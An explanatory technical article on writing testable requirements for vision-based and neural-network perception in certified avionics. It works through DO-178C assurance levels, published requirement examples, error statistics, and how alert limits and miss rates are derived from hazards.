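# Writing testable high-level requirements for learned and vision-based perception in certified avionics

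## How airborne software is certified and what a vision component does

Avionics are an aircraft's electronic systems, including displays, autopilots, navigation receivers and the computers that support them. Software performs many of their functions. Before an airliner can enter service, its manufacturer must show an aviation authority that the aircraft, including its software, meets the airworthiness rules. That authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. For software, engineers write requirements that specify what a program must do, build the program, and collect evidence that it does what the requirements specify and nothing else.

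This works well for functions whose correct output a person can state as a rule, such as a warning that sounds below a given height. It works badly for software that uses camera images. Such software turns a few million pixels into an estimate, such as how far the aircraft is from the runway centreline, and nobody can write out the rule that leads from one to the other. Engineers can still write requirements for how wrong the estimate may be and how often, and for what the software must report about its own uncertainty. It is hard to word these requirements so that a test can show whether the software meets them.

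### From hazard to assurance level

Two documents shape most of this work. ARP4754, a recommended practice from the engineering society SAE International, covers the development of aircraft and their systems. Revision B is *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023); the FAA's *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011) recognises revision A. DO-178C, from the US standards body RTCA, covers software. Neither is law, and the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes DO-178 as an acceptable means of compliance but not the only one. EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017) has matching terms for Europe. Few applicants had proposed an alternative when the NASA researcher Michael Holloway wrote *Making the Implicit Explicit*, which describes the previous edition, DO-178B, as the primary route to approval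 for about two decades.

Under ARP4754, engineers list the functions of the aircraft and ask what could go wrong with each and how bad the result would be. Each answer is a failure condition, which is a state that arises from failures or mistakes and affects the aircraft or the people in or near it. The severity of the condition determines how rare it must be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) has five severity classes, each with a probability "on the order of" the figure in the table below. The last column shows the development assurance level that normally goes with each class.

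| Failure condition | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of margin, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ or less | D |
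| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

The probability is an average over the whole fleet. Engineers take the number of times they expect the condition to occur over the lives of all aircraft of the type and divide it by the total hours those aircraft will fly. In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely the failure is.

The letters grade the rigour of development, not the probability of failure. Hardware wears out and breaks at rates that engineers can estimate, but a mistake in a program is there from the start, so the FAA distinguishes "errors" from "failures". Exhaustive testing can find the mistakes in a simple system. A complex system has too many states for that, so the developer relies on development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct mistakes in requirements, design and implementation, with more rigour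 where the consequences are worse. Level B therefore does not represent a measured failure rate of one in ten million hours.

In *Challenges in the Certification of Computer Vision-Based Systems for Civil Aeronautics*, Boniol, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2020) from ONERA, the French aerospace research centre, imagined a function that tells a self-driving aircraft where it is on the taxiway. Its worst failure condition is that "the function provides a wrong position without the error being detected". The aircraft might then hit a vehicle or a person, so they classed the condition as hazardous, which sets the target at 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. They supposed that the function uses two vision components, each developed to Level B and allowed an undetected wrong output at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per flight hour. If the two err independently, both go wrong in the same hour about once in 10⁸ hours, which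 is within the target. This calculation is invalid if fog causes both to err at once, so the example includes a separate requirement that no common failure defeat both components.

### From requirement to object code

DO-178C applies once the system engineers have decided what the software must do. Development then has four steps: high-level requirements, low-level requirements together with a software architecture, source code, and executable object code. An invented but fairly ordinary example, an altitude alert, shows how these steps relate.

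- System requirement: the aircraft shall alert the crew within 2 seconds of straying more than 300 feet from the selected altitude.
- High-level requirement: the software shall set the alert signal within 1 second of the measured altitude differing from the selected altitude by more than 300 feet.
- Low-level requirement: every 100 milliseconds, subtract the selected altitude from the measured one; if the difference exceeds 300 feet in either direction for three cycles running, set the alert flag.
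- Source code: the few lines of C that do this.
- Executable object code: the compiler's output, which runs on the aircraft's processor.

A high-level requirement states what the software must do, but not how. A low-level requirement has enough detail for a programmer to write code from it, and one high-level requirement may need several of them, as the certification specialist George Romanski explains in Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*. Some requirements don't come from a higher-level requirement, and DO-178C calls these derived requirements. The three-cycle rule above is one, because a programmer would add it to keep a single noisy reading from setting off the alert. The developers must send derived requirements back to the safety engineers, who check that they have not introduced a new hazard.

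Traceability means that an engineer can follow the links between levels in both directions. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, describe it as tying each requirement to the code that implements it, the tests of that code and the test results. In the example, the three-cycle rule has a recorded link up to the alert requirement and another down to its lines of C. Compliance means that the lower level also satisfies the upper one. Three cycles take 0.3 seconds, which is within the 1 second allowed. A twelve-cycle rule could be traced to the same requirement but would violate it, because twelve cycles take 1.2 seconds.

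*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of coverage. Engineers check that every requirement has tests, and then that those tests exercise the structure of the code. For example, tests at 290 and 310 feet exercise the alert threshold. If no test runs a line that silences the alert during a climb, then a test or a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there. Verifiability depends on how a requirement is worded. The summary of DO-178C in *Software Evidence in the Aviation Domain* describes it as being "checkable for correctness by a person or tool". Engineers can check "within 1 second" with a stopwatch, but they cannot check "promptly" because it sets no time limit.

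The amount of checking depends on the level. Holloway counted 71 objectives at Level A, 69 at Level B and 63 at Level C, while Level E has none. He also identified an unstated assumption in DO-178C, that software which is correct with respect to its requirements will not contribute to unsafe conditions. This holds only if the safety engineers, working outside DO-178C, have put the right requirements in. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) explains that a program can therefore satisfy its high-level requirements perfectly and still fail to perform its intended function. It adds that DO-178C calls for accurate requirements without defining "accurate". These problems matter little for an altitude alert, because a reviewer can read the requirement and see whether it is right. That is harder to judge when a camera replaces the altimeter, so the high-level requirement becomes the weak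 point.

### Two ways from image to position

A hypothetical camera-based function reports the aircraft's position relative to the runway during final approach. It produces 20 outputs a second for two minutes, or 2,400 per landing. Its lateral alert limit is 10 m, which means that any larger sideways error must be reported. The function could calculate position from the images by tracking whatever visual features are in the scene, or by recognising points on the runway itself.

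ONERA's stereo visual odometer, eVO, dates from 2013 and tracks camera position and orientation using two cameras fixed a known distance apart. As Boniol and colleagues describe it, the software picks out distinctive details in the left image, typically corners, and finds the same details in the right image. Each detail appears at a slightly different place in the two images, and the software uses that shift to work out where the point lies in space. It rebuilds a small three-dimensional map from these points about once a second. Between rebuilds, it follows the same details from one left image to the next and computes, 20 times a second, the camera position and orientation that best explain how they have moved.

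There are always some wrong matches. The odometer discards them using RANSAC (random sample consensus), which computes a trial answer from a few randomly chosen points, tests it against all the others, and repeats. This method is very effective, but its random choices are hard to reconcile with DO-178C's expectation that the same input always produces the same output.

An odometer measures movement from wherever it started. To get a position relative to a runway, the system must also recognise a landmark with a known map position, which a separate component did in ONERA's design. Distance estimates also become less accurate the farther the aircraft is from the runway. The shift of a point between the two camera images equals the focal length times the camera spacing, divided by the distance. With cameras 1 m apart and a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a point 50 m away shifts by 40 pixels and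 a point 2 km away by one pixel. At 2 km, a half-pixel error means the computed distance could be anything from 1.3 to 4 km. This kind of stereo tracking therefore suits a small drone or a taxiing aircraft better than an aircraft several kilometres from the runway.

The alternative starts from the runway. Its corners have surveyed coordinates, and engineers train a neural network, on many images in which the corners are already marked, to output the pixel at which each corner appears. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose numerical settings, the weights, come from that training and not from a programmer. A solver then searches for the camera position and orientation from which the corners would appear closest to where the network put them. In symbols, it chooses the pose *p* that makes

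Σᵢ | uᵢ − π(p, Xᵢ) |²

as small as possible, where Xᵢ is the surveyed position of corner *i*, uᵢ is the pixel the network found, and π is the camera model that predicts where a point at Xᵢ should appear from *p*. Four corners supply eight numbers, enough to fix the six unknowns (three of position, three of orientation) with a little to spare. The spare information is valuable, because corners that no single position can explain are a sign that something is wrong.

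The network is the only part of this system that is new to certification. The solver is conventional code, and Dmitriev and colleagues take DO-178C to apply without change to the conventional parts of such a system. However, nobody can identify which of the network's weights implement a given requirement, and standards for machine learning are an attempt to fill that gap. ONERA's use of geometry to measure motion and networks to recognise objects reflects the field as it stood in 2020. Three years later, Durand and colleagues called vision-based landing a widespread application in autonomous flight and used it to demonstrate their method for certifying learned models.

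Either design can produce a badly wrong output even when every part works and the code has no bugs. For example, glare can wash out the image, or rain can remove the contrast that the matching depends on. Boniol and colleagues call such situations algorithm-associated hazards and argue that safety analysis has to count them as failures.

### What an error covariance is

Both pipelines can supply, with each position, an estimate of its likely error, usually as a covariance matrix. Suppose an accurate independent instrument shows that the camera function's sideways and height errors on four occasions were (+3, +1), (+1, +1), (−1, −1) and (−3, −1) metres. The covariance matrix of these errors contains the average squared sideways error, which is 5, the average squared height error, which is 1, and the average product of the two errors, which is 2.

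| | Sideways | Height |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways | 5 | 2 |
| Height | 2 | 1 |

The numbers on the diagonal are variances, in square metres. Their square roots are the standard deviations, which give a typical size of error, about 2.2 m sideways and 1 m in height. The 2 off the diagonal is the covariance. It is positive because errors to the right occurred with errors upward, and it would have been near zero if the two were unrelated. A full position needs a 3×3 matrix, and position with orientation needs a 6×6 matrix.

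In flight, the software predicts the covariance matrix from an assumed pixel error and the geometry of the scene, because it has no independent instrument to measure the actual errors. A runway 45 m wide and 3 km away spans 30 pixels at a focal length of 2,000 pixels. One pixel of error in that width moves the computed distance by about 100 m, so the predicted variance along the approach path should be large. The navigation system uses these predictions when it combines the camera's position with one from satellite navigation. It gives more weight to whichever position has the smaller stated variance, whether or not that variance is accurate.

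### The two example requirements

Boniol and colleagues gave two examples of high-level requirements for the visual odometer (VO) when explaining what DO-178C means by the term. One is that the odometer must output a relative position together with a covariance for its error. The other is that "any erroneous output is detected by a high covariance". Both were offered in passing, in a parenthesis, and it would be unfair to treat them as finished work. The first is close to a copy of the paper's one-line description of the odometer's function. The second restates the taxiway hazard, a wrong position that goes unnoticed, as a requirement to detect it.

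They are still a good place to start because they identify the two things the rest of the aircraft needs from a perception function: a usable estimate and a warning when the estimate is not usable. As worded, though, neither has a number in it, and the second rests on the assumption that a large error always comes with a large covariance.

Boniol and colleagues reviewed DO-178C's main demands and concluded that vision software could meet only two of them, explicit requirements and a bounded execution time. They judged compliance, determinism and coverage difficult if not impossible to achieve. But the same paper describes a complete formal specification of a learned perception function as almost impossible, so its conclusion about explicit requirements seems less secure.

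## What a perception requirement must state to be testable

Whether a vision function can have explicit requirements depends on how much a requirement must specify. A requirement is testable if two competent testers, working separately with the same component and test data, reach the same verdict. Being able to run a test is not enough. Two testers could run a landing function on the same thousand images and still disagree about whether it passed if the requirement does not define a passing result.

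Engineers have a fairly complete method for writing requirements for conventional control software. The FAA's 2009 requirements handbook demonstrates it with an infant incubator's thermostat. The writer first gives the ideal value of every output for every mode and condition. Two rules, heater on when too cold and off when too hot, don't cover what the heater does between the two temperatures, during start-up or after a fault, so the full set has five. The writer then adds a tolerance for each numerical output and a latency, which is the longest time the output may take to respond. The heater's latency is 6 seconds because the incubator warms or cools by at most 1°F a minute, or 0.1°F in 6 seconds, which matches the accuracy of the temperature sensor. Where an output has no meaningful value, the writer marks it UNSPECIFIED so that nobody relies on it.

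Even this recipe does not guarantee that testers will agree. For sensor readings above the valid range, the handbook's text sets the temperature in the software to 105°F, but the accompanying table sets it to 110°F. A program that uses 110°F would therefore pass a test based on the table and fail one based on the text.

The handbook distinguishes a quantity in the world, such as the incubator's temperature, from the input that the software reads. The thermostat's software connects them with a formula, dividing a 16-bit number by 256 to recover the temperature. Nobody can write such a formula from pixels to position, but the requirement can instead limit the difference between the function's output and the aircraft's actual position. Somebody then has to measure the actual position, and the limit has to be statistical because the error varies unpredictably from image to image.

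With those additions, a perception requirement needs eight things.

| The requirement states | Without it, testers can disagree about |
|---|---|
| Quantity and coordinate frame | whether "position" is a distance or an angle, and from where |
| Reference truth | whether a discrepancy is the component's error or the measuring instrument's |
| Tolerance | how large an error is acceptable |
| Conditions | whether a failure at dusk or in haze counts |
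| Statistic and its probability | whether the limit applies to the average error, to 95% of errors or to the worst |
| Unit counted | whether ten bad seconds are one failure or 200 |
| Delay allowed | whether a correct position that arrives late is correct |
| Behaviour without a valid output | whether silence, a warning or the last known position is acceptable |

### Measuring and counting errors

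A tolerance on sideways deviation in degrees is a different requirement from one in metres, and a component can meet one and fail the other. In March 2021, Daedalean and the FAA flight-tested a visual landing system with a camera under the wing of a Cessna 182. They expressed sideways deviation as an angle, measured from a point on the centreline 2 km beyond the runway threshold. On one approach, the system stayed within 0.3° of the satellite navigation track for most of the way. An angle of 0.3° is 30 m to the side at 2 nautical miles from the threshold, but 13 m at 0.3 nautical miles.

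In the same tests, the team compared the camera's output with ordinary GPS because nothing more precise was available, and assumed a GPS uncertainty of 10 m. That was reasonable for a demonstration but too imprecise to judge a function with a lateral alert limit of 10 m. If the camera's position is 12 m from the GPS position, the camera could be wrong by anything from 2 m to 22 m. On another runway, the system slightly underestimated its distance and height because it sets the scale of the scene from the runway width in its database, and that width was wrong. Testers might disagree about whether to blame the component or the database. A requirement can prevent this by stating whether errors in supplied data count as errors of the component.

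If a requirement says only "accurate to 2 m", the choice of statistic alone can change whether a system passes. For example, of the 2,400 outputs during one approach, 2,280 might be wrong by 1 m and the other 120 by 12 m.

| Reading of "accurate to 2 m" | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 1.55 m | Pass |
| Root mean square error | 2.85 m | Fail |
| 95% of errors | 1 m or less | Pass |
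| Largest error | 12 m | Fail |

If the 120 bad outputs are consecutive, the aircraft has flown for six seconds on positions whose error exceeds the alert limit, and this still passes under two of the four readings. Boniol and colleagues list mean squared error as a usual measure for localisation and ask how such measures relate to the hazard analysis of the full system. They relate poorly in this example, because many small errors offset a few dangerous ones in an average.

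Whether the tester counts errors per output, per approach or per hour matters as much. Suppose each output has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the alert limit. If the errors are independent, about one approach in five contains at least one. If they come in bursts of 240, as they might when glare lasts 12 seconds, the same rate per output affects only one approach in a thousand. Camera errors tend to persist while their cause is in view, so a rate per output is of little use for judging a landing unless the requirement also covers how long errors last. Hourly rates are also ambiguous, because the function runs for only two minutes per landing. An hour of its operation covers 30 approaches, while a one-hour flight normally includes one.

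### Conditions, delay and silence

*LARD 2.0* (2026), a paper on datasets for autonomous landing, notes that published vision-landing work rarely sets out its operational design domain in detail. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) does so for a runway detector. It requires distinctive markings, a fully visible runway, a position inside a defined approach cone for exactly one runway, and clear daylight without adverse weather. The cone has numerical limits, but "clear daylight" has none, so two testers could disagree about whether evening light qualifies.

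Daedalean and the FAA also set numerical limits on light and weather. The sun had to be more than 5° above the horizon and visibility more than 4 km. Distance, approach angle, pitch and roll had limits too. On the evening flight, the FAA pilots noted that the system failed to detect a runway they could see. The final landing took place in low light, well outside the operating limits. Both testers would exclude such a landing under the 5° rule, but if the rule were "when the runway is visible", they would first have to agree on who must be able to see it.

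A partly numerical list of conditions can still leave some of them without measurable limits. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann et al., 2023) describes a system that reads airport signs and specifies the system's operating conditions as requirements on the image datasets. Distance ranges from 10 to 16 m in 2 m bands, and camera height from 1.0 to 1.9 m. Weather is listed as fair, rainy, snowy or foggy, but no visibility figure separates fair weather from fog.

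A requirement has to limit the age of the image behind each output and define the error as the difference from the true position at a stated moment. Otherwise delay is easy to overlook, because a late position can look accurate when a tester compares it with the image that produced it. The computer in the 2021 flight tests could search for the runway only once every 1.4 seconds, so between searches the system extrapolated the runway's place in the image from the camera's rotation. During hard turns it lost the runway for a few seconds. At 35 m/s, a typical approach speed for a light aircraft, the aircraft travels 49 m in 1.4 seconds.

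Finally, the requirement must state what the function does when it has no reliable output. On two approaches in Florida, a parallel runway came into view, the system's uncertainty rose very high, and it gave no guidance, which was probably the safest response. But if the requirement says only that the system "shall provide guidance", a strict tester would fail it for giving none, while a lenient one would not. The runway sign system handles this with a validity flag, which its monitor sets to FALSE when two different networks disagree.

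That monitor's requirement also refers to a tolerance without giving its value. The monitor must block the output when the networks' results "do not fall within the specified tolerance", so a tester who had only the requirement could not have decided whether the monitor passed. Dmitriev and colleagues chose the value afterwards from the networks' test results. They measured how far the networks' boxes around a sign overlapped, as a fraction of their combined area, and set the minimum at 0.32 to keep availability above 95%.

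### Two published requirements

ONERA's example requirement was that "the VO estimates the relative position and provides error covariance". It sets no condition on the values in the covariance matrix. A program could report a position of zero and the same matrix for every image, without reading the image. The wording allows one tester to pass this program because it outputs an estimate and an error covariance, and another to fail it because an estimate should bear some relation to the truth. The requirement also doesn't state what the position is relative to, so it supplies only half of one of the eight items in the table, a quantity without a frame. Boniol and colleagues themselves ask for high-level requirements that are complete and explicit.

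*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, July 2026) gives a more developed example. The FAA-sponsored report, by GE researchers, describes a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft to the middle of the runway after touchdown. It has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds its own perception subsystem, in which a filter removes images unlike the training data and a small neural network computes the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and its angle to the centreline. The flight management system combines the results from the three subsystems and sends steering commands to the autopilot. A failure could be catastrophic, so the team assumed design assurance level A.

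The network and its data came from earlier work at Stanford. The images are from the X-Plane 11 flight simulator and show a single runway at Grant County International Airport. The camera was on the right wing of a Cessna moving along the runway. Before training, the Stanford researchers cropped each image, converted it to greyscale and reduced it to 8 by 16 pixels. They trained one network on each of four conditions (morning, afternoon, overcast and night) and a fifth on all four together, using 179,327 images. Paul and colleagues adopted the all-conditions network.

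The system-level requirement is that the perception subsystem "shall compute the angle" between the aircraft's centreline and the runway's during approach and landing. The high-level requirement assigns the same task to the network, provided the network has received a filtered image. Unlike ONERA's wording, this identifies the angle exactly, but it still specifies no tolerance, statistic, reference or delay. The network's other output, the sideways distance, has no requirement at either level, although the steering depends on it.

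The all-conditions network had a test loss of 2.7 under overcast skies, 3.2 in the morning, 3.7 in the afternoon and 15.7 at night. (A network trained only on night images did worse at night, at 21.6.) The requirement gives no way to decide whether 15.7 is acceptable. The network computes an angle from every night image it receives, so on a literal reading it passes whatever its loss.

Adding a limit on the loss would not help much, because the loss combines the squared errors of both outputs. If it is a plain sum in square metres and square degrees, the root mean square angle error at night could be anywhere from zero to 4.0°, depending on how much of the loss comes from the sideways distance. The maximum for the three daytime conditions is 1.9°, so with a tolerance of 2° the network would pass by day, but the loss would not show whether it passed at night. Pooling the conditions would hide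 the problem, since the average loss over all 26,396 test images is about 6.4.

Two conditions in the wording also cause problems. The requirement covers approach, when the aircraft is in the air, but the images show an aircraft on the runway. The requirement also applies only to images that pass the filter, so the filter determines which images the network must handle. If the filter rejected every night image, the network would meet its requirement at night without processing any.

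None of this is a serious criticism of Paul and colleagues, who wrote the requirements to illustrate a method of arguing that a learned component is safe. They point out that engineers need details of the operating conditions to set error tolerances, and they list as an open question how to quantify the failure probabilities of learned models in order to write suitable requirements. They also wrote requirements for the training data and for disagreement among the three channels. But their safety argument includes a claim that the network satisfies its requirements, and as worded, even a network that is always wrong would satisfy them.

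### The approach function rewritten

For the camera function on final approach, ONERA's single sentence becomes five requirements that share a set of definitions.

- **Position** is that of a marked point on the airframe, in metres. The origin is the middle of the runway threshold, with axes along the centreline, to the pilot's right and upward.
- **Lateral error** is the difference between the reported and the reference sideways position at the moment the camera took the image. Errors in the runway database count.
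- **The reference** is a satellite receiver with ground corrections, independent of the camera and accurate to 0.3 m in 95% of readings.
- **The operating conditions** are a paved runway with clear markings, fully in view; the sun more than 5° above the horizon; visibility of at least 8 km; a distance of 4.8 to 0.6 km from the threshold, which takes two minutes at 35 m/s; and a position up to 60 m either side of the centreline.
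- **A test group** is one combination of sky (sunny or overcast), distance (three equal bands) and side (more than 20 m left, within 20 m, more than 20 m right).

The requirements are then as follows.

1. *Accuracy.* In each test group, the lateral error shall be at most 3 m for at least 95% of the outputs that the function flags as usable.
2. *Stated uncertainty.* With each usable output, the function shall supply a 3×3 error covariance matrix in the runway frame. In each test group, the lateral error shall be at most twice the stated lateral standard deviation for between 93% and 97% of usable outputs.
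3. *Validity flag.* The function shall flag every output as usable or not usable. The probability that an approach contains a misleading output, meaning a usable one with a lateral error above 10 m, shall be at most *P*. While the flag is "not usable", the position and matrix are unspecified.
4. *Delay.* The function shall deliver an output every 50 milliseconds, no more than 200 milliseconds after the camera took the image. If it has no new position in time, it shall set the flag to "not usable".
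5. *Availability.* On at least 99% of approaches within the operating conditions, the function shall flag at least 95% of the 2,400 outputs as usable.

The numbers are illustrative except for the 10 m alert limit and the output rate, and *P* has to come from the hazard analysis. The set still needs accuracy limits for height and distance along the approach. The requirements don't mention a network, runway corners or a solver, so testers could apply them to any design.

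Each of the five requirements rules out a trivial way of meeting the others. A function that flags every output as "not usable" never gives a misleading output and has no errors in usable outputs to count, so it fails only the availability requirement. The test groups catch the program that always reports zero. Pilots and autopilots keep close to the centreline, so on a typical set of well-flown landings this program might be within 3 m of the truth 95% of the time without using any images. It fails once the tests include aircraft well to one side. The 97% ceiling catches a function that reports an enormous matrix every time, because such a matrix covers all its errors.

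The uncertainty requirement checks the matrix over many images but does not make it change when an image is bad. A function could therefore attach the same matrix to every image in a test group and still pass, provided the matrix fit the group's average error.

The definition of a misleading output follows satellite navigation practice, which Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, adapt to runway images. For each component of position or orientation, they define the integrity risk as

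P( |x̂ − x*| > ℓ and ‖r‖ < τ )

where x̂ is the estimate, x* the true value and ℓ the alert limit. The residual *r* measures how badly the image points fit the estimated position, and τ is the value above which the function rejects its own output. Both halves have to be true. A large error that the function rejects costs availability but does not mislead. The two requirements therefore pull against each other. A lower τ catches more bad outputs and also discards more good ones, and, as Bruvik and colleagues observe of error bounds, excessive caution preserves integrity at the expense of availability. If an engineer writes down only one of the two limits, the developer can meet it by giving up the other.

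### What requirement languages add

Engineers often write requirements in a restricted form of English to keep out vague or incomplete sentences. The Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS), which dates from 2009, requires writers to separate the condition from the response, using set words such as "when" and "while". NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) has fields for scope, condition, component, timing and response, and turns the completed sentence into a logical formula about how signals change over time. Other tools can then check a set of formulas for conflicts, such as two rules that set the same flag to opposite values.

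These languages suit part of the approach function well. The delay requirement and the rule for the flag when no position is ready translate almost directly into FRET, and the timing field would remind a writer who had forgotten about delay. The accuracy requirement fits less well because there is no field for "95% of outputs". A writer can give "lateral error at most 3 m" as the response, but the formula then applies to every output, so one error of 3.1 m in a thousand landings violates it.

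In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism from work on cars. In their EARS example, whenever lane markings are visible, a lane detector "SHALL output the detected lane positions to the lane tracker". This follows the template, but a detector that puts every lane in the wrong place would satisfy it. They also describe FRET as a template for deterministic components and extend it with fields for the context (a subset of the operational design domain), the metric, the acceptance criterion, the number of inputs over which to judge it, the probability of failure, and the confidence.

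One requirement on their perception system lets the sideways error stay above 0.66 m for at most 143 frames in a row, and sets the probability of breaking this rule at 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour in all operating conditions. A related requirement limits extrapolation from earlier detections to 0.94 seconds. Together they cover the tolerance, the persistence of errors and part of the behaviour when detection fails, all of which the EARS sentence left open. Neither specifies a reference truth, and the first gives no frame rate, although 143 frames last 1.4 seconds at 100 frames a second and 4.8 seconds at 30. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the confidence field to later work. Until it has a value, two testers who agree on every error in the data can still disagree about whether there is enough data to pass the component.

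Using a template also doesn't ensure that the number in a field is correct. To turn the 0.66 m limit into a requirement on the network itself, Shahbeigi and colleagues require the mean squared error of correctly detected lanes to be below 0.66 m. The unit is wrong, because squared error is measured in square metres, and the change of statistic weakens the limit. A detector that places both lane markings 0.8 m too far to the left in every image has a mean squared error of 0.64 m² and passes, although its error is always above 0.66 m.

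## Deriving error limits and probabilities from hazards

The approach function's requirement on misleading outputs contains two numbers, the 10 m alert limit and *P* (the probability that an approach contains a misleading output). Nobody can choose either number by studying the software. The alert limit depends on how far off course the aircraft can be before it is in danger. *P* depends on how serious the outcome of a misleading output would be and on what else might prevent that outcome.

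### Sharing a target between components

In ONERA's taxiing example, the limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour on undetected wrong positions led to a limit of 10⁻⁴ for each of two level B components, the odometer and the network that recognises landmarks. Boniol and colleagues chose the 10⁻⁴, introducing it with "let us suppose". Limits of 10⁻³ for the odometer and 10⁻⁵ for the network would also multiply to 10⁻⁸, and an engineer might prefer them if the network were easier to improve.

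The rule that no common failure may cause errors in both components matters more than either limit. Suppose that one in a thousand of the odometer's undetected errors has a cause that also produces an error in the network. Those shared errors alone would occur at 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is the entire target. ONERA's design makes shared causes likely, because the network uses images from the left of the odometer's two cameras. Boniol and colleagues list overexposure as a hazard for the network, but an overexposed left image would also give the odometer fewer details to match.

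Experiments with conventional software give further reason for doubt. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) recounts a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which different people wrote programs to the same requirements. The programs failed on the same inputs substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A later analysis of the same data found that a majority vote among three versions was 5 to 9 times better than a single version. In ONERA's calculation, adding the second component makes the system 10,000 times better. The comparison is loose because an odometer and a landmark detector work in different ways, while the experimental programs all did the same job. Even so, the presence of two components is not enough to justify a factor of 10,000.

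The GE runway alignment system has a stricter target. Paul and colleagues class both the loss of its steering data and misleading data as catastrophic, which normally means a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. They don't divide this among the three camera channels. If the flight management system used the middle of the three values, two channels would have to be wrong together. Again assuming independence, each could then err at a rate *q* for which 3*q*² = 10⁻⁹, or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Their safeguard is an announcement when all three channels disagree for 10 consecutive cycles. If all three run the same network, unfamiliar light may well cause them to produce the same wrong answer, and there would be no announcement.

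### From runway width to alert limit

An alert limit comes from geometry. The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*, issued in May 2026, sets criteria for landing in low visibility with radio or satellite guidance. They assume a runway 150 feet (45.7 m) wide and require the outermost wheels to touch down within 70 feet (21.3 m) of the centreline, which leaves 5 feet to the edge. The probability of landing farther out must not exceed 10⁻⁶ when nothing has failed, or 10⁻⁵ with an undetected satellite navigation fault of any size.

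The criteria don't cover cameras, but the same reasoning applies. Part of the 21.3 m goes to the aircraft itself, since its wheels are to the side of its centre. Another part goes to control error, which is how far gusts and imperfect steering carry the aircraft from the path it is trying to follow. What remains is available for position error:

alert limit = 21.3 m − distance from aircraft centre to outer wheel − control error

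A light aircraft might have its wheels 1.5 m from its centre. If its control error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2.3 m, the error exceeds 9.8 m to a given side in one landing in 100,000. The alert limit is then 21.3 − 1.5 − 9.8 = 10 m. With an undetected position error of exactly 10 m, this aircraft would land safely in all but one of 100,000 attempts, as the FAA requires.

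The limit is sensitive to each input. An airliner with its outer wheels 6 m from its centre and the same control error would have a limit of 5.5 m. On a runway 30 m wide, with the same margin at the edge, the light aircraft would have a limit of only 2.2 m. The approach function's operating conditions specify a paved runway with clear markings but not its width, so the 10 m limit is not justified on a narrow runway. The conditions need to specify a runway width of at least 45 m.

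This calculation treats the position error as constant until touchdown. The FAA allows the same treatment for satellite guidance, because a constant error is the worst case. An autopilot follows a constant 10 m error to the ground, but it barely has time to respond to an error that changes sides with every image. Some camera errors are constant, such as those caused by a wrong runway width in the database. But the approach function stops 0.6 km before the threshold, and a pilot who can see the runway from there could correct an offset of more than 10 m. An engineer who wants a looser limit for that reason has to state who or what guides the aircraft over the last 0.6 km and show that they can make the correction.

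### From a missed sign to a miss rate per image

A limit per flight hour for a whole component must still be translated into a requirement on a neural network. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, surveyed the literature and found little work that does this systematically. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through a complete aviation example.

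The example is a system that warns the crew of a taxiing aircraft when they approach a No Entry sign. A neural network checks images from a forward-facing camera for the signs. The design comes from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024), where the system can also brake automatically, but Pai considers only the warning. The pilot is supposed to see the sign anyway, so a missing warning is a minor failure condition, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

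The next step uses a fault tree, a diagram of how part failures combine to cause the failure condition. The tree allots a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to the vision component missing a sign. An average flight encounters two signs, so Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

The system has several chances to detect each sign. An aircraft taxiing at the maximum 30 knots covers 46 m in the 3 seconds the pilot needs to react and another 20 m while braking. Detection starts at a distance of 85 m, which leaves 19 m, or about 1.2 seconds, enough for 12 images at ten a second. The software confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of the 12 images, consecutive or not, so the system misses the sign when the network misses it in 7 or more.

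Let *p* be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. If the images are independent, the number of misses follows the binomial distribution, and

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the 12 images are the misses. With *p* = 0.1, the term for exactly 7 misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. The terms for 8 to 12 misses bring the total to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the target. The total reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is about 0.124.

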